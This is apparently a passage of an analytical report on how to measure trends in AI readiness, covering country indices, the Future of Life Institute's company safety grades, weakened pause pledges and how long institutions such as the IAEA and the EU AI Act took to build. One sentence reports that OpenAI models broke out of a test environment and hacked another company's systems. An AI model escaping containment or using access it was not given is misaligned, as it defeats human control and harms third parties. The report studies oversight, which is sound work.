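A single edition of an index can't show whether countries are becoming more prepared. About six of the 24 countries have stable incident reporting. If only two had it a year earlier, the group is improving quickly, but if six already had it three years earlier, progress has stalled. The tiers also leave out speed and volume, so a reporting system that handled one incident can reach the same tier as one that handled hundreds. A "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence, so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are.

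The World Internet Conference plans to repeat the report every year, which would give an assessor the series of dates needed to find a trend. Small changes will still need careful interpretation. One country is about 4% of the sample, so a change in its tier can move a share by about 4 percentage points. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy alike, so a single EU law could raise a share by 12.5 points. Tiers also depend on the starting date for counting actions. If next year's edition still counts everything since January 2024, a country whose regulator intervened once and then stopped will keep its tier. If the edition uses a later starting date, that country may drop a tier even though its institutions haven't changed.

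### How far the indices disagree

Some indices have only one usable edition, so finding a trend with them would mean taking a country's 2023 level from one index and its 2025 level from another. This would work only if the two indices measured the same thing. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares seven leading indices and finds average correlations of only 33% to 47%. A correlation of 100% would mean that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and zero would mean that one set is no help in predicting the other. At 47%, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another, and at 33%, about 11%.

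*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) found an average correlation of 47% among five indices: those of Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford University and Tortoise Media, and a broader OECD index of digital progress. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 33%. The correlations vary widely between pairs. Oxford Insights and the IMF agree closely, at 93%, while Tortoise and the OECD are almost unrelated, at 5%. The Responsible AI index and Stanford's have a correlation of −44%, so countries that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, while those of the United States are only four apart.

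The bank's note gives five causes:

- The compilers define AI readiness differently.
- They miss what is hard to count, such as innovation in informal businesses.
- Their data lag behind the technology.
- They apply the same yardstick to countries in very different circumstances.
- Their measures fit poorly with the way AI transforms whole economies.

Levy Yeyati's earlier version named politics instead of the last item, meaning that each index contains a view of what kind of AI future is desirable. Both versions warn that governments may "invest for the index", passing reforms mainly to raise a score.

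Some of this disagreement is harmless, since an index of research output should differ from an index of human rights. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that differences in country coverage and publication dates also lower the correlations. But measures of innovation, which are supposed to measure similar things, still have an average correlation of only 58%.

The 93% correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is also less helpful for finding a trend than it looks. Countries differ greatly in wealth and administrative competence, and these change slowly. Two indices can correlate almost perfectly because both place countries like Denmark ahead of countries like Chad, yet show different results for whether Denmark improved last year. To identify a yearly gain, an assessor would need to know whether changes in the indices correlate, not just their levels.

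### Why successive editions may not form a trend

Using a single index avoids this problem but has others, most obviously that compilers change what they measure. Oxford Insights' 2024 edition covered 188 countries and had 40 indicators in three pillars, the Tashkent Times reported. For 2025, Iida and colleagues moved to 69 indicators in six pillars. They also changed the underlying question from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They had good reasons, since the narrow focus on public services left out the harms of AI and the rest of the economy. But the difference between a country's 2024 and 2025 scores now reflects changes in the index as well as changes in the country.

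China rose from 23rd to 8th between these editions. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities and think a complete picture would put it higher still. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have happened years ago, before the compilers had evidence of it.

Ranks make a trend even harder to find because they depend on how other countries do, so a country can fall while improving or rise without changing. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* reported that the country had climbed 16 places to 60th in the 2025 Oxford index, and called this a sign of accelerated institutional development. But the index had changed its indicators and added seven countries since the previous edition. Oxford Insights also found errors in the scores it published in December 2025 and replaced them in January, and the corrected table puts Kazakhstan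 58th. The country may well have improved, but a rise of 16 places can't be converted into a yearly gain towards a required level.

In a similar case, China and the United States swapped first and second place among the 14 countries in both editions of AGILE. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop mainly to the repeal of an executive order on AI safety, which lowered one indicator. The repeal was a real event, and an assessor would do better to record it, with its date, than the change in rank it caused.

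An index built on old data can miss a recent change. The IMF uses the latest available year for each indicator, so a single score can mix several years. Its figures for education spending and science graduates are ten-year averages. If a government raised education spending by half this year, the average would rise by about 5%. These choices make sense for comparing countries, because they smooth out odd years, but they make the index slow to reflect a reform. A World Bank analysis of which countries do better than expected given their economies uses the IMF's 2023 scores. For a country that has reformed since then, those scores describe conditions before the reform.

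Compilers also have to fill gaps where a country has no data. Zeng and colleagues base their estimates partly on the country's past performance. This is reasonable for completing a table, but it can create a trend that nobody observed. If a country improved for three years and then stopped reporting, the estimates may show it still improving.

The scaling step can reverse a trend. If a country's raw capacity to respond to AI incidents rises from 50 to 55 while the leader's rises from 80 to 100 and the lowest country stays at zero, the first country's scaled score falls, because its capacity drops from 62.5% to 55% of the leader's.

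| Invented figures | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Country's raw capacity | 50 | 55 |
| Leader's raw capacity | 80 | 100 |
| Country's scaled score | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | 55 / 100 = 55% |
| Score with last year's scale kept | 62.5% | 55 / 80 = 68.75% |

The country has become 10% more capable, but its published score has dropped by 7.5 points. If the required level is a raw capacity of 60, the country has halved its shortfall in one year and will be ready in another year at the same pace. An assessor who put the published scores into the time-to-ready formula would conclude that the country was moving away from the target and would never reach it. Keeping last year's highest and lowest values as the ends of the scale solves this. The required level becomes 60 / 80 = 75%, the country gains 6.25 points a year, and the formula correctly gives one more year. The leader then scores 125%,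 which looks odd in a ranking but doesn't distort the trend.

A change in the lowest value also affects other countries' scores. If the lowest country had improved from 0 to 10, the country in the example would have scored (55 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 50%. Adding a country to the index can also change the other countries' scores if it sets a new highest or lowest value.

### Finding years that can be compared

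The IMF's index covers only 2023, and the World Internet Conference and Rost have each published one assessment. AGILE offers a partial series. Zeng and colleagues compare years for indicators whose definitions stayed the same, and they re-rank the original 14 countries among themselves so that the 26 countries added later don't affect the result. The clearest comparison is of documented AI incidents, which measure danger rather than readiness. These roughly doubled from 2023 to 2024, rising 1.8-fold in the United States and 2.1-fold elsewhere. The increase suggests that the required level of readiness is rising, because incident-response teams have more to do, although better reporting may account for some of it.

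An indicator can also stop being informative when every country reaches the maximum score. All 40 countries in AGILE have published a national AI strategy, so counting strategies can no longer show progress among them.

The yes-or-no facts behind the World Internet Conference's assessment may be the best material for a longer series. The assessors recorded the document, publisher and date for each finding, so someone could apply the same rules as of 31 August 2025 and count how many countries would already have qualified for each tier. The result would probably overstate progress, because repealed rules and deleted web pages are harder to find, which would make the earlier count too low. It would still keep the countries, indicators and rules the same, which the Oxford index has not done.

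Any series also needs an estimate of its random error. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) compares Oxford Insights' scores for 2020 and 2021, describing Germany's 1.7-point fall as significant and also reporting a 0.6-point fall for Sweden. A reader can't tell whether either country's readiness declined without knowing how much a score would vary if the compilers scored the same evidence again.

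Rost considers it more important to find out whether societies are building readiness than whether they are ready now. In the Sentience Readiness Index, whose top score was 49 out of 100, AI language models did the initial scoring and human reviewers then corrected it. Rost also measured how much scores varied between repeated runs. For the 15 jurisdictions scored at least three times, the standard deviation averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 with no change in the country.

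If two yearly scores each have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or about 6.2 points. An assessor could be fairly confident that a change was real only if it exceeded roughly twice that, or about 12 points. Averaging ten runs each year would lower this threshold to about 4 points. The reviewers' corrections may make the published scores steadier than single runs. But a newer language model might score the same evidence differently, so Rost would need to rescore the old evidence with the new model before comparing years.

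With single runs, the progress of the invented country B, which gains 12 points a year, would be only just detectable after one year. Country A gains 2 points a year, so its progress would take about six years to detect.

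## Finding a trend in ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded the leading AI companies in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The overall scores are a poor guide to whether the companies are improving, but some of the individual facts the institute collected are better guides.

### How the institute grades a company

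The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gather evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also send every company a questionnaire about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. The evidence goes into grading sheets, which seven outside reviewers received in June 2026.

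The reviewers are mostly academics, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each grades the domains closest to their own expertise, from A+ to F, against a written standard, not against the other companies. In the first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a B meant very rigorous assessment in every risk domain, with some outside assurance. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converts the grades to numbers (A is 4, B is 3, C is 2), averages them within each domain, and averages the six domain scores.

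Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score. One of them, existential safety, covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company that improved from D to B in information sharing would gain 0.33 points overall, as much as it would for the same improvement in existential safety.

The table gives each company's overall grade and score, followed by its existential-safety grade.

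| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13); D+ | C+ (2.64); D | C+ (2.67); D | C+ (2.66); D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32); D- | C (2.10); F | C+ (2.31); D | C (2.28); D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55); D | C- (1.76); D- | C (2.08); D | C (2.01); D |
| Meta | F (0.65); F | D (1.06); F | D (1.10); F | D+ (1.32); F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11); F | F (0.62); F | D (1.12); F | D- (0.88); F |
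| xAI | D- (0.75); F | D (1.23); F | D (1.17); F | F (0.65); F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37); F | D (1.02); F | F (0.47); F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98); F | D- (0.87); F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33); F |

These grades come from the scorecards. The text of the 2026 edition gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest on its scorecard is D+.

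### Whether the scores show progress

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores also barely changed. Among the American companies, only Meta's rise of 0.22 points and xAI's fall of 0.52 are large enough to need much explanation.

Over a longer period, the answer depends heavily on the starting date. If an assessor sets the required level at a B, or 3.0 points, Anthropic is 0.34 points short. It has gained 0.53 points since December 2024, a pace that would bring it to a B in about a year. But it has gained only 0.02 points since July 2025, and at that pace it would need 17 years.

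Most of the difference comes from the first interval, when the institute also changed the index most. The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had 33 indicators, down from 42 in the first edition. It replaced most of the indicators for transparency, renamed that domain "information sharing", and moved lobbying into the governance domain. Anthropic's grade rose from D+ to A- in the renamed domain and from C+ to A- in governance. Together these two domains added at least 0.56 points to its overall score, which rose by only 0.51. Anthropic may well have become more open in those seven months, but an assessor can't tell how much of the rise came from that and how much from the new definition of openness.

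The panel changed too, from seven members to six, then eight, then seven again. Only Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on all four panels. If a panel of seven replaces one member with someone who grades a full letter more harshly, every average falls by 0.14 points, nearly five times OpenAI's decline. With four reviewers in a domain, the same replacement lowers that domain's average by 0.25. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a separate average for the four continuing members.

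Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panellists share its worries. This is a good reason to be cautious about the level of the grades, but it matters less for the trend, because a consistently severe reviewer can still notice an improvement. A bigger problem for the trend is a reviewer who becomes more severe over time. In 2026 the grading sheets listed the requirements of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois beside the companies' evidence. The institute told reviewers that these requirements were only context, but a practice that looked generous in 2024 may look ordinary once a law requires it.

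Adding companies distorts the trend less here than adding countries does in the national indices, where a new country can shift every country's scaled score. The company grades are absolute, so adding Mistral in 2026 didn't change any other company's score. Meta rose from sixth to fourth at least partly because its own score improved, since its new score would also have beaten the companies ranked fourth and fifth in December.

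The domain grades show how much change an average can hide. The earlier grade in each pair comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain, December 2025 to July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | D to D+ |
| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ (no change) | D+ to C- |
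| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | F (no change) |
| Governance and accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | D to D+ |
| Information sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | D- to D+ |

Anthropic's total hardly changed, although four of its grades rose and two fell. Meta made its largest gain in information sharing, where answering the institute's questionnaire is one of the ten indicators. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI, for the first time, didn't. Part of the contrast between the two companies may come from this change, although Meta's improvement also reflects the fuller safety framework it published.

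A company's total score can rise while its record of harm gets worse. OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.21 points in the second half of 2025, while its grade for current harms dropped from B to C-. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes much of the fall in this grade across companies to incidents involving ChatGPT, though the institute had also changed some of the benchmarks. Still, the total would have badly misled an assessor interested in harm to users.

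DeepSeek's scores show roughly how large a change must be to mean much. They went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. In that time the company published no safety framework and never scored above F for existential safety. Some of the swing may reflect real events, but it is hard to believe that DeepSeek became nearly three times as safe in five months and then lost most of the gain. Meta's change of 0.22 is small compared with either of these changes.

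### Counting the same practice in each edition

An assessor can avoid many of these problems by choosing a practice with a stable definition and counting the companies that follow it. Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, are a good example.

The 2024 edition describes two such trials about biological weapons. Anthropic asked 30 participants to answer harmful questions about biology using either Claude, a version of Claude without harmlessness training, or only a search engine. Meta randomly assigned pairs of people to plan the main stages of a chemical or biological attack with or without its model, and experts judged the plans. By July 2025, Anthropic was the only company running human trials of biological risk. In 2026, the institute found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed.

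The number of trials fell from two to one to none while the models became much more capable. This count omits trials on other models, and a company that already assumes its model is dangerous may see less need for a trial. But the count tracks a specific function, finding out whether a model helps people do harm, and a change of reviewers cannot explain the fall.

Although testing declined in this one important case, other counts went up as companies published more documents. Of the six companies in the first edition, three had published a safety framework by the end of 2024 and five had by the end of 2025. The sixth, Z.ai, still hasn't. As of July 2025, one company had published its whistleblowing policy, and a year later two had.

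### Pledges to pause

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, all six companies in the first edition promised to write safety frameworks that included conditions for pausing development if they couldn't manage the risks. That autumn, the reviewers already thought none of the three published frameworks explained those conditions well enough.

By July 2026, the institute reported, four companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own.

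| Company | Framework in force in June 2026 | Change to the pledge, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider it, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The pause commitments in earlier versions no longer have any effect |
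| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Meta weakened its commitment to pause |

Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also said that a single company can't implement some of the strictest safeguards without help from governments. Both points have some force, but one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because every developer can now excuse itself by pointing to another.

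The index captured this poorly. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that condemned its retreat, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. The reviewers gave these grades because Anthropic's framework had the most detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat models, and provided for outside review of its risk reports, while Meta had described its threats more thoroughly. But for an assessor who wants to know whether a company would stop, a fuller description of a danger doesn't make up for a weaker promise to stop. The 2024 edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses, but the institute dropped it when it adopted a new set in 2025, so improvements elsewhere can hide a decline in that commitment.

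The documents show that companies' commitments began to erode before 2026, though dating each retreat by the edition that reported it would suggest a sudden collapse that year. OpenAI's framework was more than a year old when the 2026 edition criticised it, and the company's framework grade had risen in the meantime. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) had already observed in July 2025 that companies were abandoning earlier voluntary commitments.

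The pledges weakened, but it is less certain that readiness itself fell. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, dropping its pledge to do so didn't change how it would act. OpenAI, whose framework lets it adjust its requirements, reportedly paused training twice between July and September 2026, so a company can pause without an unconditional promise. However, outsiders lost the ability to predict when a company will pause and a standard to hold it to if it doesn't.

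The new conditions also lengthen the lead time. A company's leadership can order a unilateral pause in a day if it wants to, but the safeguard now depends on an agreement between rivals and perhaps governments, which could take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a coordinated slowdown, but only if several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, stop together on the same verifiable terms. The institute notes that nobody has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

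### What a dated goal would look like

Quantitative thresholds would make frameworks easier to track over time, and reviewers have complained about their absence since the first edition. The companies put numbers on the harms they want to prevent. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the companies are much vaguer about which test result would oblige them to act, so two of them could report that they are below their thresholds and mean very different things.

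Russell has proposed a far stricter standard. Cumming quotes him asking companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors, and saying that they admit it could be one in ten or even one in three. His figure sets a required level, which the letter grades don't. But no company can measure its own risk anywhere near that precisely, so the figure can't yet serve as the end point of a trend.

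Goals with dates are easier to use. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists planned improvements in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic presents these as public goals rather than firm commitments, and says it will grade its own progress. An outsider should copy each goal, with any target date, on the day it appears. Suppose a company promises a complete log of its AI development work by January, moves the date to June in a later version, and finishes in May. The work would be four months late, but someone who read only the latest version would think it was a month early. After ten or twenty such goals, an assessor would know how far that company's promises usually slip and could correct its next estimate.

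Laws can set deadlines that companies can't quietly move. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The institute believes that the fuller frameworks of 2026 coincided with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The best explanation for the mixed record may be that companies improved what the law was about to require while relaxing their voluntary commitments.

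### A second rating

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' frameworks on how well they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, but scored both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower than in its previous ratings, in October 2024. But over almost the same months, the Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C for Anthropic and from D- to D+ for Google DeepMind.

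Both organisations ranked Anthropic first and rated even Anthropic poorly, but only one organisation's ratings showed it improving. Both had revised their methods between ratings, which may explain the whole difference. It would be a mistake to choose one series because its trend is more welcome.

Later agreement between the two ratings would also be weaker support than it seems, because the institute now uses SaferAI's indicators for this domain. In 2026, SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers still choose the grades, but if SaferAI missed a change in a company's framework, the reviewers would probably miss it too, and both ratings would contain the same error.

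### How far documents reflect practice

The evidence so far depends mainly on what companies publish, which critics can reasonably call a poor proxy for what the companies do. The institute largely concedes this. It assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't check them, and it often can't distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that doesn't disclose good ones. For instance, it can't assess how much each company spends on protecting its model weights from theft.

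A rating can be too high or too low. The institute scored Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI earned credit for extensive external testing, then disclosed in the questionnaire that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Those tests came too late for dangers that begin with internal use, such as automated AI research. In the other direction, Chinese companies' low grades partly reflect a system in which firms rely on state regulation and publish fewer voluntary policies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose customers add the safety controls themselves.

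The gap between documents and practice probably changes over time, which makes a trend in the ratings less reliable than if the gap were constant. Ratings give companies a reason to publish more, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If a company responds by writing down what it has done for years, its score rises but its readiness doesn't. Its published score would rise in the same way if it hired a safety team, which would improve its readiness.

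Outside investigators with access to a company's staff and data can sometimes tell the difference. METR caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, whereas a reviewer grading from public documents would most likely have given the company credit for conducting the survey. In its investigation inside the company, METR also used models and records that no index's reviewers had seen.

METR's findings are limited as evidence of a trend because they cover only Anthropic, and nobody can yet compare them with an equivalent inspection of xAI or DeepSeek, or of Anthropic two years ago. The index covers more companies and dates, but its evidence is much shallower. An assessor could combine the two approaches by asking METR or a similar group to use internal access to check a few of the index's indicators, with the same questions each year. Even three or four companies would be enough to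 show whether the published grades and actual practices were changing together.

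## Estimating how long public institutions take to build

Trends are useful for abilities that improve a little every year, but not for an agency that doesn't exist yet. The invented country B had a fast-rising score but would still have been late, because its new incident-response agency had a lead time of five years. The best source for lead times is usually the record of how long similar institutions took to build.

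An assessor must first decide when an institution counts as finished. Governments tend to use the *founding date*, when a law passes or an office opens, but the assessor needs the *working date*, when the institution first performs its function on a real case. The two can be far apart, as a test of post offices showed. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes how researchers posted ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries. All of these countries had adopted an international convention that requires members to return undeliverable foreign letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned every letter within 90 days, while 25 countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time.

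### Timing each stage

Building a typical inspectorate takes six stages. Someone publishes a proposal, a legislature passes a law, the government provides money, the agency hires staff, it writes rules, and it carries out its first working inspection. The last stage should count as complete only when an inspection could find a real problem and get somebody to fix it, which rules out ceremonial visits.

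| Invented figures, in months | Quick | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to published proposal | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Proposal to law | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| Law to funding | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hiring | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Writing rules | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| First working inspection | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Total, one stage after another | 24 | 60 | 150 |

If the danger arrives in four years, the typical agency will be ready a year too late. Hiring staff and writing rules at the same time would save that year but leave no time to spare.

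The typical total is also too optimistic as a forecast, because a stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early. Suppose each stage has a one-in-ten chance of taking as long as the slow figure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If the slow stage is passing the law, the total rises from 60 months to 90. In practice, one cause, such as a change of government, often delays several stages at once. This makes bad delays rarer but longer. A reasonable estimate for this agency would be about five years, though seven or eight is quite possible and twelve can't be ruled out.

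The stage times should come from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and not from the agency's own plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, partly because they imagine each step going well and neglect how earlier projects turned out. Whether a past case is similar depends mainly on what the institution does and who has to agree to create it. For example, a body that a minister can create alone belongs in a different class from one that needs a treaty.

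The slowest case in a small reference class is not a reliable upper limit on how long a new institution will take to build. If the new case is no different in kind from *n* earlier ones, its chance of taking longer than all of them is 1 / (*n* + 1). That chance is one in four with three earlier cases and one in twenty with 19.

The reference class also has to include failures. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 but still has no formal inspection process, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Averaging only the inspectorates that exist today leaves out such cases and underestimates the lead time.

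### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Proposals to govern AI often take as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States, Britain and Canada first called publicly for nuclear safeguards in November 1945. A United Nations commission then tried for three years to agree on a plan but failed, and President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in December 1953.

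According to *Years in Review* (Wedekind, 1997), the International Atomic Energy Agency's own chronology, eight governments began drafting the agency's statute in 1955. The Soviet Union and three others joined them early in 1956. A conference of 82 states approved the text that October, and it came into force in July 1957. Founding the agency took three years and seven months from Eisenhower's December 1953 speech proposing it.

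The agency took much longer to start work. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute and later managed the agency's external relations, recalled that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that by 1957 "not one of the four was in early prospect". The agency's board approved its first safeguards agreement, for one small Japanese reactor, in January 1959 despite vigorous opposition. It approved general rules in 1961. Wedekind dates the first inspections, at a research reactor in Norway, to that year, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the first one in 1962. On either date, the agency took at least seven years to become a working inspectorate.

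Even then its inspectors could do little. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), the terms the board had to accept in 1961 required inspectors to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their airport and route, and its officials could accompany them everywhere. The Soviet Union likened the safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries. When it unexpectedly changed its mind in 1963, the board soon extended the system to large reactors. This suggests that political agreement had taken longer than the technical work.

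The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and obliged members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a system for this in 1971. But West Germany and Japan, whose membership was crucial to the treaty, feared industrial espionage, so the system normally limited inspectors to agreed points in facilities that governments had declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running an extensive weapons programme that the inspections had missed. The agency reviewed the whole system, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

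| What the IAEA could do | Date | Years after the 1953 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exist in law | 1957 | 3.6 |
| Inspect a declared research reactor | 1961 or 1962 | 7 to 9 |
| Draw up safeguards for almost every type of plant | 1968 | about 15 |
| Cover declared material in most industrial countries | mid-1970s | about 22 |
| Offer agreements with wider powers to look for secret sites | 1997 | 43 |

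How long the IAEA took depends on which kind of inspection is being compared. Someone planning to inspect declared AI data centres could use the figure of seven to nine years, but 43 years is the better comparison for finding hidden ones. For much of those 43 years, governments weren't trying to give inspectors the power to find hidden sites, so it would be too pessimistic to treat the whole period as continuous effort. The change took six years once Iraq had exposed the gap.

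Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The early IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but he finds that the weapons programmes it missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. This gives some support for starting with a weak inspectorate, although Iraq came close to building one. The IAEA still can't impose penalties itself. As Wasil and colleagues explain, it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

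### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and regulates general-purpose models. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at very different times.

| Part of the Act | Date | Time after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Law comes into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
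| First eight prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| First formal questions to developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates result from a delay. The rules for AI used in screening job applicants and similar tasks were originally due in August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission had proposed moving them to December 2027. The EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

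One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. That standard took 41 months, compared with the 23 planned for the whole set, and the rest are still unfinished. An assessor estimating a similar task could start by multiplying the official schedule by 1.8 and treat the result as a minimum.

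National governments were late too. They had to name their enforcement authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. The count may exaggerate the problem, because a country might have chosen an authority without appearing on the list. It still measures preparation better than the date of the Act, which is the same for all 27.

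Postponing a deadline gives institutions more time but doesn't ensure that they use it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment changed little of substance, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". People who want stricter rules could share her worry about the delay. If the missing standards and authorities aren't ready by December 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

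Oversight of general-purpose models kept to its schedule, and the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of these models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, and that it has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. The requests show that the office has begun to use its powers, but they are weaker evidence that it could find a danger a company had missed or hidden. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

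Stan also reports that, days before the powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. For such incidents, the arrival date came slightly before the working date, even though the AI Office met its own schedule.

The lead time for this part of the Act is shorter than the table implies. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, so the new function became part of a law already in progress. The July 2026 amendment similarly added a ban on apps that generate non-consensual sexual images. The European Commission's *AI Act* page dates that ban to December 2026, less than five months after the amendment appeared. Adding a duty to an existing institution belongs in a much faster reference class than building a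 new one, provided the institution has people to carry it out.

### Britain's fast start and Illinois's audits

The UK's AI Security Institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In May 2024 the institute published test results for five language models. It was founded six months after the announcement and published results after thirteen, a small fraction of the time the IAEA or the AI Act took.

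The institute was fast mainly because it skipped some of the stages. Ministers set it up inside an existing department, so it needed no act of Parliament. The first announcement included its funding. It recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and the summit gave everyone a deadline. Because companies let it test their models voluntarily, it didn't have to write binding rules or wait for anyone to challenge them.

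The same choices left it without legal power to demand a model, inspect a company's internal systems or stop a release. Its lead time was about a year for testing models that companies agree to share. To estimate the lead time for ordering a company to halt dangerous research, an assessor would have to add the whole time needed to pass a law. Ministers can also alter such a body quickly. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the institutes in Britain and the United States both had new names within two years of Bletchley. The 2025 summit also replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action".

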